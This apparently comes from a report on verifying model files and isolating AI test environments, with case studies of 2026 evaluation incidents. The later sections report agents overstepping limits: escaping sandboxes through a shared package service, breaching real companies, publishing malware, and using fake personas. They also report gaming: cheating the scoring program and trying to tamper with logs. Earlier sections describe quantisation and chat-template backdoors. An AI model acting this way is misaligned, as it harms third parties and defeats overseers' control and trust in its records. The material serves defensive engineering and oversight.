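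A signature is useful only if a program checks it, and the programs that start models often don't. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in Kubernetes, the widely used software that starts and schedules programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes can run an admission check before a program starts, such as verifying the signature on its container image, but the model usually isn't in that image. In KServe, a common platform for serving models, a helper program downloads the model from online storage after the admission check has finished, so the check doesn't cover the model's contents.

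Kliukovkin compared four ways of delivering a model. Two deliver it as a container image, and an admission check can tie the approved reference to the contents, although current tools need extra configuration for one of them. No admission check can do this for the other two, which include ordinary downloads from cloud storage and Hugging Face. If someone has tampered with the storage, the server still starts and answers customers with the altered model.

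He proposes that the helper program verify the model, because it handles every byte. To see what this would cost, he timed downloads on one cloud server, using files as large as typical models and filled mostly with random data:

| Download | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash computed during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash computed afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

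Hashing during the download adds almost no time, because the processor hashes data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards adds 53% for the larger file, which no longer fits in memory, so the machine must read it from disk again. These figures exclude the time needed to check a signature, which Kliukovkin didn't measure. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote. He also wrote two of the delivery methods he compared, but he has published his test software and data.

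Under the proposal, the server must refuse to start if the signature file is missing. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. The attacker could also restore an older model that has a genuine signature but perhaps a weakness the company has since fixed. To prevent this, the deployment should require a valid signer and the exact hash in the approval record.

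The helper checks the model only once, so another program with access to the same folder could change the files after the download and before the model server reads them. If the server restarts but the helper doesn't, the server reads the files again without a new check.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to check models later, once the weights are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). An ordinary hash works through a file in sequence, which suits a GPU badly. Sentry instead cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one number remains. The publisher must sign a number computed the same way.

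The pair timed this on six models, from 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Their fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The 269-fold speedup came from the largest model with SHA-3, a hash function that ran slowly on the comparison machine. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special circuits for, the speedup on the same GPU was at most about 30-fold. Copying the model into one continuous block before hashing doubled the memory it needed, while hashing it in place took only 54 MB extra for a model of 8.6 GB.

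Training data needs a different method because training programs shuffle it. Sentry hashes each example and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{LtHash}(\{M_1,\dots,M_k\})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(M_i) \bmod q.$$

The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so the program can keep a running total as they arrive and compare it with the signed total at the end. In batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data-loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor. The stored hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger. The program can detect a wrong total only after the whole dataset has passed through, when the model may already have trained on the bad examples.

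Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware and assumes that the machine doing the check is secure. The largest model it was tested on is small compared with current language models. Hashing during the download is simpler for a model that a server downloads once and runs for weeks. Sentry makes more sense where servers reload models often or where insiders can reach the local disk.

### The signed file may not be the file that runs

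People who run language models on their own computers usually use quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision. Often a volunteer makes the copy. The developer's signature covers the original file, so it won't match the smaller one.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy comes from the original. The obvious method is to repeat the quantisation and compare the results bit for bit. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, excluding two that held no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process. The original weights and calibration data appeared to be available for 148, but no file or model page fully described how the quantisation program had been built, and the GGUF format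 has no field for that information.

That detail matters because of rounding. Quantisation software stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale, and searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. The search repeatedly computes $ab+c$. Some processors round once, at the end, and others round after the multiplication too:

$$\mathrm{round}(ab+c)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathrm{round}(\mathrm{round}(ab)+c).$$

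When two scales are almost equally good, the difference can decide between them, and the stored weights change.

The result of zero out of 198 is less serious than it sounds, because the files can sometimes be rebuilt by supplying the details their pages omit. Liu and Tsai tested eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one of the eight, and none of the four in the popular 4-bit format. After working out the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. Forcing all machines to round in the same way made their outputs identical in most tests and had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744.

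The volunteer could sign the small file, but the signature would show only who made it. Someone who had planted a backdoor during quantisation could also produce a valid signature. A verifier can't dismiss small differences as harmless rounding either, because in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, about two million altered weights could pass for normal variation between machines. A few carefully chosen changes made the model continue "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every statistical check the pair had devised missed them.

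An organisation can avoid most of this by quantising the model itself. It verifies the original's signature, makes the copy, records the software build, settings and hash of the calibration file, and signs the result. For copies made by others, Liu and Tsai want the maker to sign a list of all the inputs, so that independent parties can rebuild the file and publish whether it matches. The list should include the chat template, the text that frames each conversation, since other researchers have hidden backdoors in the template without changing the weights.

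The rebuilding trial covered three model families, but one publisher had made all the quantised copies, and the trial tested only quantisation on ordinary processors. Rebuilding also can't detect an attack in which the original is prepared to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, because an honest rebuild will reproduce the bad copy exactly.

### Testing a model behind a supplier's interface

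A buyer who rents a model has no file to hash. The supplier could in principle sign each answer together with the version that produced it, but Sharif writes that no production system does this, so the buyer can only compare answers.

Suppose the shop had rented its model and scored 571 out of 600 on its reference questions at approval. A month later the score is 559. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the drop may be chance. The useful evidence is in the questions whose result changed: say 17 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the model is the same, each of those 22 changes was equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

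$$p=2\sum_{k=17}^{22}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{22}\approx 0.017.$$

A different model with the same accuracy would pass this test, so the shop should also compare the wording of answers. At approval it sends each of several dozen prompts many times and saves the replies. Later it repeats the exercise and computes some measure of distance $D$ between the old and new replies, such as how often their opening words differ. It then mixes old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance again. After $B$ such shuffles, the result is

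$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a distance of at least }D}{1+B}.$$

If nothing has changed, the real split is just one more random split, so $p$ falls below 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any measure of distance, although a poor one will miss more real changes.

The buyer therefore chooses the false-alarm rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated. A test that runs every night at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in thirty nights, if the results are independent. At the 0.1% level the chance is 3%, but the test misses more changes or needs more queries.

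The rate of missed changes depends on how different the new model is. Take the simplest case, a prompt that the approved model answers with "yes" a fraction $p_1$ of the time and its replacement a fraction $p_2$. To detect the swap four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the buyer needs roughly this many replies before and after:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

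| Share of "yes" before and after | Replies needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | About 350 |
| 70% and 65% | About 1,370 |
| 70% and 69% | About 33,000 |

The last row assumes the supplier sends only one request in ten to the model in the first row. Using many prompts and whole replies lowers the numbers, because each reply then carries more information than a yes or no, but partial substitution is still much harder to detect than a complete swap.

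An alarm doesn't show whether the supplier replaced the model, quantised it, added a filter or moved it to different hardware. If the supplier is dishonest, a test that raises no alarm is also weak evidence that the approved model is running, because the supplier could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the approved model. Buyers can make this harder by keeping the prompts secret and scattering them among ordinary requests.

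With a closed model, the buyer can detect only changes made after it took its first sample. If the supplier had already substituted a cheaper model by then, the buyer will be comparing later samples with the substitute, not the approved model. Open-weight models rented from a hosting company are easier to check because the buyer can verify the developer's signature on the published weights, run them on its own machine with the same settings, and compare the results with the host's replies from the first day.

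## What must separate an adversarial testing zone from everything else?

Security teams separated test systems from live ones long before they had models to test. Control CM-4(1) in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, covers this practice. An organisation first tests a change in a separate environment, looking for harm from "flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice". Test activity must not disturb live operations, and live information must not accidentally pass into the test environment. The separation can be physical, using different machines, or logical, using software to keep the environments apart on shared machines. Canada's version of the control, also on myctrl.tools, leaves organisations that rely on software to decide how strong the mechanism must be.

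CM-4(1) is in the baseline for high-impact systems. NIST's January outline lists it as a candidate for moderate-impact AI systems too, which would make it apply to the CV screener.

The control suits ordinary software better than AI. An ordinary program runs the code its developers wrote, but an agent chooses its own steps, and Anthropic warns that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The model's files may also contain malicious code, as some pickle files on Hugging Face did. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, so they can't count on it to refuse anything. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November 2026, cautions against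 relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

CM-4(1) mentions only the test and operational environments. An agent with a network connection can also harm third parties' computers, as several did in 2026. A testing zone must therefore be separated from outside systems as well as from production.

### Staging environments and regulatory sandboxes

A staging environment is a copy of production used to test releases before they go live. The furniture shop uses one to check that each release starts and can reach the payment system. Because staging should closely resemble production, it often shares production's network and login system, and sometimes holds a recent copy of customer data. A malicious model file opened there could steal passwords that also work on the live service.

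A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a company try a new product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes on real customers. The EU's AI Act provides for these sandboxes. Joining one gives a company advice and perhaps some legal protection, but it does not technically isolate the systems being tested.

### Where each part sits

Suppose the shop wants to test a new assistant that can issue refunds and run small programs. One machine holds the model's weights and generates text. When the model outputs a command to run, the software that conducts the test (the harness) runs it on a separate, disposable machine (the sandbox). Stand-ins for the order database and payment system run elsewhere in the zone. The harness, network gateway, log store and stop switch are outside the sandbox.

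*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also separates the model, the harness and the place where commands run. AISI notes that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack the harness. The harness should therefore treat everything that comes back from the sandbox as untrusted data.

If the shop rents its model, the weights stay with the supplier, so the zone needs at least one outside connection. A gateway can hold the supplier's key and pass requests only to that service. Some suppliers also offer web search or code execution that runs on their own machines, where the shop's firewall can't control it. The testers have to turn these features off in the request settings and check that the contract permits attack testing.

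### Eight boundaries

The compute boundary stops code in the sandbox from taking over the host machine. A container is a group of programs that can access only selected files and connections. The host's kernel, the core of its operating system, enforces this limit for every container on the host, so one flaw in the kernel can expose them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker inside it must also defeat the software that separates it from the host.

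How well a container isolates a program depends on how it is launched. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast two ways of launching one with Docker. The first gives the container the host's whole disk and control of Docker itself. The second gives it no network, a read-only system, one gigabyte of memory and at most 128 processes. AISI found that advanced models frequently broke out of containers with mistakes like those in the first launch, which is a good reason to put the container inside a virtual machine.

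The network boundary protects production and outsiders from attack and keeps stolen data in. The safest starting rule is to refuse all traffic, then open named routes through a gateway that records their use. US agencies recommended such an allow-list in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The firewall must be outside the sandbox because a program can ignore proxy settings inside it. Name lookups also need control because a program can put a stolen password into the name of a website it looks up, and whoever runs that site's name server will receive it.

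Separate identities limit what an agent can do if it escapes the zone. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user. The zone should have its own accounts that work nowhere else, and the Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. An even safer design gives the agent only a dummy key, which the gateway replaces with the real one when it approves a request.

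The shop can test with invented customers and orders. A bank testing a fraud classifier has a harder task, because scores on unrealistic transactions mean little. If it must use real transactions, it should remove names and account numbers and protect the rest as it would in production. Testers can also plant canaries, which are fake records or passwords that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. The US agencies suggest using them to detect agents that have gained access beyond their intended bounds.

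The testing zone shouldn't be able to alter model files, so it can read from the registry but not write to it. A version with its safeguards removed must never reach production, so production servers reject anything signed with the zone's key. A cap on uploads from the zone makes large weights hard to steal. At 1 MB an hour, a 14 GB model would take 14,000 hours, or about 19 months, to upload. Someone could still steal a small fraud classifier or a password within the first hour.

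Shared services are easy to overlook because staff think of them as background infrastructure. A package mirror, for example, fetches software libraries from the internet and supplies them to the zone, so it is connected to both. In one of the 2026 failures, models got out through an unknown flaw in such a service. The zone should have its own mirror with a frozen set of packages and no live connection to the internet. Shared services can also leak information. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent learnt about the institute's other research through one.

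Logs are evidence only if the agent can't edit them. The test environments in *Claw-Eval* (2026) run simulated services outside the sandbox, and each service records the requests it receives. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) also keeps its record of calls on the server side. Testers can then compare what the agent reported with what the services received. Agents can still write hostile instructions into logs, so testers should treat log text as untrusted input when a language model helps review it.

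Finally, someone needs a way to stop a run without the agent's cooperation. Straiker, which sells a hardened sandbox, argues that the agent must not effectively control anything used to observe, contain or destroy a test. The stop should cut the network first and revoke credentials, then freeze the machines so investigators can examine them. It should also work automatically if monitoring fails. Finding the right colleague may take five minutes, and an agent that sends two requests a second would send 600 in that time.

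Before each run, the testers can check all eight with harmless attempts to cross them:

| Boundary | What the testers try | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | List the sandbox's disks, devices and privileges, then exceed its memory limit | Only the approved items appear, and other machines keep working |
| Network | Contact a public site, a production address and the cloud's internal credential service, and look up an outside name; then use an approved route | The first four fail and the approved route works |
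| Credentials | Search for keys, then try a zone account on production | No real keys, and production refuses the account |
| Data | Search for known customers, then use a canary password | No matches, and the alarm sounds |
| Model files | Alter the weights, write to the registry, and offer a zone-signed file to a production server | All three attempts fail |
| Shared services | Request an unlisted package and upload a new one | The mirror refuses both |
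| Logs | Send numbered events, then try to delete one | Every number is present outside the sandbox |
| Stop switch | Start a harmless busy program and order a stop; repeat with the monitor disconnected | The program halts within the agreed time, both times |

Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, recommends checking that forbidden routes fail and approved ones work. A failed connection doesn't prove that the firewall works, because the website may be down. The testers should therefore also check that they can reach the same site from outside the zone and that the refused attempt appears in the gateway's log.

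These checks catch only mistakes that somebody thought to look for. The US agencies therefore recommend that people and AI systems attack the controls before use. They recommend using AI attackers only where the attackers' stray actions couldn't harm critical systems.

### How much isolation does each kind of model need?

AISI describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host resists an escape, and what the model can reach over the network. Its toolkit offers Docker containers as an easy start and virtual machines for high-risk tests. The AISI engineering playbook likewise matches containment to the risk of the work. No official scale sets a level for each kind of model, but a reasonable set of minimums would be:

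| Under test | Main danger | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from a trusted source | Leaked test data | A locked-down container with no network and separate accounts |
| Chat model without tools | Hostile files, stolen weights, harmful text | The same inside a virtual machine, with restricted access to transcripts |
| Agent with tools | Actions on real systems | A new virtual machine for each run, simulated services, a short allow-list and live monitoring |
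| Cyber-capable model without safeguards | A skilled search for ways out | Dedicated hardware, practice targets inside the zone, no route to the internet, and a person watching who can stop the run |

The isolation level a test needs depends on its most dangerous feature. A classifier from an unknown source in pickle format should be tested in a virtual machine, because loading a pickle file can run code. A chat model that can execute programs counts as an agent, even if its supplier calls it something else.

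The level of separation in the last row is expensive to build, and few organisations need it. The Australian guidance concentrates on these higher-risk tests, in which a model has reduced safeguards or can execute code or use tools, credentials or networks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies want designers to expect that agents will frequently find misconfigurations, and want senior leaders to accept the risk before such runs start. A company that can't build this level should hire an evaluator with a suitable zone or leave the safeguards on.

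### What goes in, what comes out and what gets wiped

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* proposes writing down what may enter a sandbox, what may leave and what survives, each with the evidence required. For the shop's assistant, the procedure might be:

1. Staff copy the release from the registry to a quarantine machine, check its hashes and signatures, and scan the files.
2. They attach the approved copy to the model server as read-only. Expected answers and scoring programs stay on the control side, as they do in *Claw-Eval*, so the agent can't read them.
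3. The harness collects scores in a fixed format. Transcripts leave separately as plain text, since a reply may contain a malicious link or working attack code.
4. A person confirms that the run needs no investigation.
5. Staff revoke the run's credentials and destroy its machines.

*SeClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents, creates a new container for each run and destroys it afterwards, so that nothing left over can affect the next result. Data may still remain in shared folders, package caches and the simulated services. To check for this, testers can place a unique phrase in the sandbox and every service, wipe them, then search for the phrase. If the disks are encrypted, staff can also make leftover data unreadable by destroying the key.

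Some records must outlast the test. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers a configuration mistake three months later could identify which clients' runs it affected. The shop could make this possible by recording the zone's exact configuration next to the test results in the registry. A buyer of outside testing should ask for the same record.

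### Realism weakens isolation

An empty, disconnected machine is easy to secure, but testing an agent on one may reveal little about how it will behave with email, websites and customer accounts. AISI warns that an agent can detect from the emptiness that it is being tested, and may then behave differently.

But connections create risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October, it could resume most evaluation work.

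Simulated services are the best default. The shop's fake payment system can accept any refund request and record it without moving money. But it reproduces only the behaviour its programmer anticipated. If the real system rejects refunds above £500 and the fake one doesn't, the test will miss whatever the agent does after a rejection.

Recorded responses reproduce the real service's wording and errors without connecting to it. They work well for a fixed document or a known sequence of requests, but agents wander. If the recording covers 98% of the requests an agent might make, and each request is independent, the chance that a run of 50 requests stays within it is

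$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36.$$

Nearly two-thirds of runs would therefore request something that nobody recorded. The harness should stop such a run or mark it incomplete rather than invent an error message, which could change the agent's next step.

A narrow allow-list lets the agent reach the real service, with its current behaviour and its risks. The agent can send data out through a site that accepts uploads or comments, and it can even hide data in the address of a page it asks to read. The gateway should therefore restrict the kinds of request as well as the destination, although a permitted service may still have a flaw that the agent can exploit.

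Some tasks have to be tested on real services. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent worked through Apple's process for submitting an iPhone app, using email, GitHub and Apple Developer accounts created for it. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees, and the researchers made two dry runs first. Using real services is reasonable when the agent's safeguards are on and the task harms nobody. A cyber-capable model without safeguards should get simulated targets, even if the results are less realistic.

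Testers sometimes weaken a boundary to watch an agent cross it. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), the sandbox was a folder on a Mac. During baseline tests, the researchers logged shell commands that reached outside the folder but didn't block them, because they wanted to observe the agent's natural behaviour. They simulated some high-risk operations and intercepted requests to external servers. A disposable virtual machine full of invented files would let testers observe the same behaviour more safely, since the agent could search the whole disk without finding real data.

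### Attempts to grade isolation

The most detailed public scheme is georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. At 0 there is no protection, at 1 a program can ignore the restriction, at 2 software enforces it, at 3 the kernel enforces it, and at 4 the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox at all.

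The author recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. E2B, a cloud sandbox, scores 4 for compute but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets freely. Adding Warden raises the credential score to 2. The author has a commercial interest in this example, since Sessionize's speaker profile *George Fahmy* lists him as founder and chief executive of Stakpak, which makes Warden. Taking the higher score assumes that the agent can't bypass the stronger product.

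In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and agents, praises the scheme but points out that it has no layer for stopping an agent after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person. He adds that nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

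Another weakness is that a pass may be adequate for a shop assistant but far too weak for a model skilled at hacking. Under the taxonomy, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Yet he estimates from public accounts that the network boundary that failed at OpenAI in July was a 2.

A vendor's safety record cannot replace a grade. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control and reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped, but the company is making this claim about a service in its own line of business. Formal standards are still some way off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposes to help develop practices that could later inform them. For now, an organisation will learn more from testing its own configuration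 than from a product's score, because staff can still launch a highly rated sandbox with the host's whole disk attached.

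## How have isolated test environments failed?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies. All the tests measured hacking skill, but their boundaries failed for different reasons. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a service that their sandboxes shared. At Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, a misconfiguration left an internet connection open, while AISI had opened one on purpose.

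### OpenAI: flaws in a shared service

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. For these tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products.

Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Some agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that it hosted on its research network. As OpenAI explains in its technical report, many runs also shared one Artifactory credential. The isolation therefore depended on agents being unable to misuse Artifactory, and they found several previously unknown flaws in it. The trouble had begun in May:

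| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some forbidden access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of Artifactory and scanned the research network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials |
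| 8 July | Found another flaw and returned to the internet | Staff had made repairs and resumed cyber tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to the link with Hugging Face, and they stopped ExploitGym |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this history as a failure to act, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The hardest decision to defend is the one in June to let agents keep using Artifactory. Responders already knew that agents were using it to exchange messages and move through the network, but after the outage a week later, staff repaired the flaws they had found and left the agents' access in place.

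Difficult tasks made the problem worse. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they worked on a task for longer. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

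Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, revealed the break-in through a combination of signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials but did not appear to have altered public models. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

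Hugging Face used language-model agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. The agents finished in hours a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. Other response teams could install and test an open-weight model before they need it.

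Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a general way to cheat at ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

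Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the review to that one week. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence for the warning signs of May and June.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory and required every such workload to run inside a small virtual machine. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network controls, barring high-risk runs from both direct and indirect internet access, and building a tool that can halt a whole class of evaluations at once. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports that the company slowed some training of its latest models in August.

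### Irregular: a connection left open

Irregular built capture-the-flag tests for Anthropic in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three cases, involving six runs:

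- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
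- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models exploited weak passwords and other well-known faults, so none of this required advanced hacking. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

The search also missed a set of runs, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. These included an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. The January attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. When the earliest known case dated from April, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had criticised a three-month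 delay and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic has changed its explanation too. In July it called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model act as its developers intend. It cited the models' written reasoning, which kept describing the targets as simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still says that the environment misled the model and the model believed it. But when Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

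Other developers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests that should have been offline. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". The article adds that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this doesn't show that a Google model was involved.

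Irregular maintains in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that there was no sandbox escape. This is correct because the models had no barrier to break, but it hardly defends the company that built the environment. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that several incidents with one root cause are still several incidents. In its own published account, Irregular examines only the case of the matching company name.

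Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal tests, and Reuters reported on 31 August that external tests had resumed after a pause of several weeks. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

### AISI: access granted on purpose

To compare two practice networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

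On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that several attempts came close to causing it, and that human vigilance stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

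Some of the prompts were wrong and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and new live monitors are meant to block an action during a run.

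### Why nobody can compare the rates

The reviews appear to give failure rates:

| Review | Runs with an incident | Total searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, extended search | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they are based on almost the same incidents. The extended search included training records and tests unrelated to hacking, so it added hundreds of millions of transcripts but only one incident.

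AISI's rate is higher partly because all its agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's July total covers runs in which a model might have had it. AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The two organisations searched differently too, and Anthropic's first search missed a case.

In AISI's figures, incidents occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others. For the same reason, no incident rate can be calculated for OpenAI, whose agents shared stolen credentials through the message board. A useful rate would have to count only runs in which the connection was actually open, for one model on one task, with nothing left over from earlier runs.

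### Is isolation no longer enough?

OpenAI concludes from the incident that organisations must expect agents to find and combine unknown flaws, and should never rely on a single control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AISI's incident as part of a growing problem of control. If OpenAI and Scientific American are right, stronger isolation will only delay the next escape. A competing explanation is that the testers lacked ordinary controls that security teams have used for years.

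| Case | Ordinary control that would have helped | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A package service with no live internet connection, and a separate credential for each run | Agents could still have attacked other research systems |
| Irregular | A connection test before the run | The models' willingness to attack a target that looked real |
| AISI | A short list of permitted sites, and live monitoring | Misuse of a permitted site, such as GitHub |

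The Irregular cases support the second reading almost completely. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. AISI's case doesn't show that isolation failed either, because the agents left through a connection AISI had given them, without breaching the virtual machines.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence for the first reading. Its agents found a new way out one day after testing resumed, so fixing flaws one by one was not a workable defence. They also gained full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox. But when one of those agents tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out through Artifactory, which OpenAI had left accessible for convenience.

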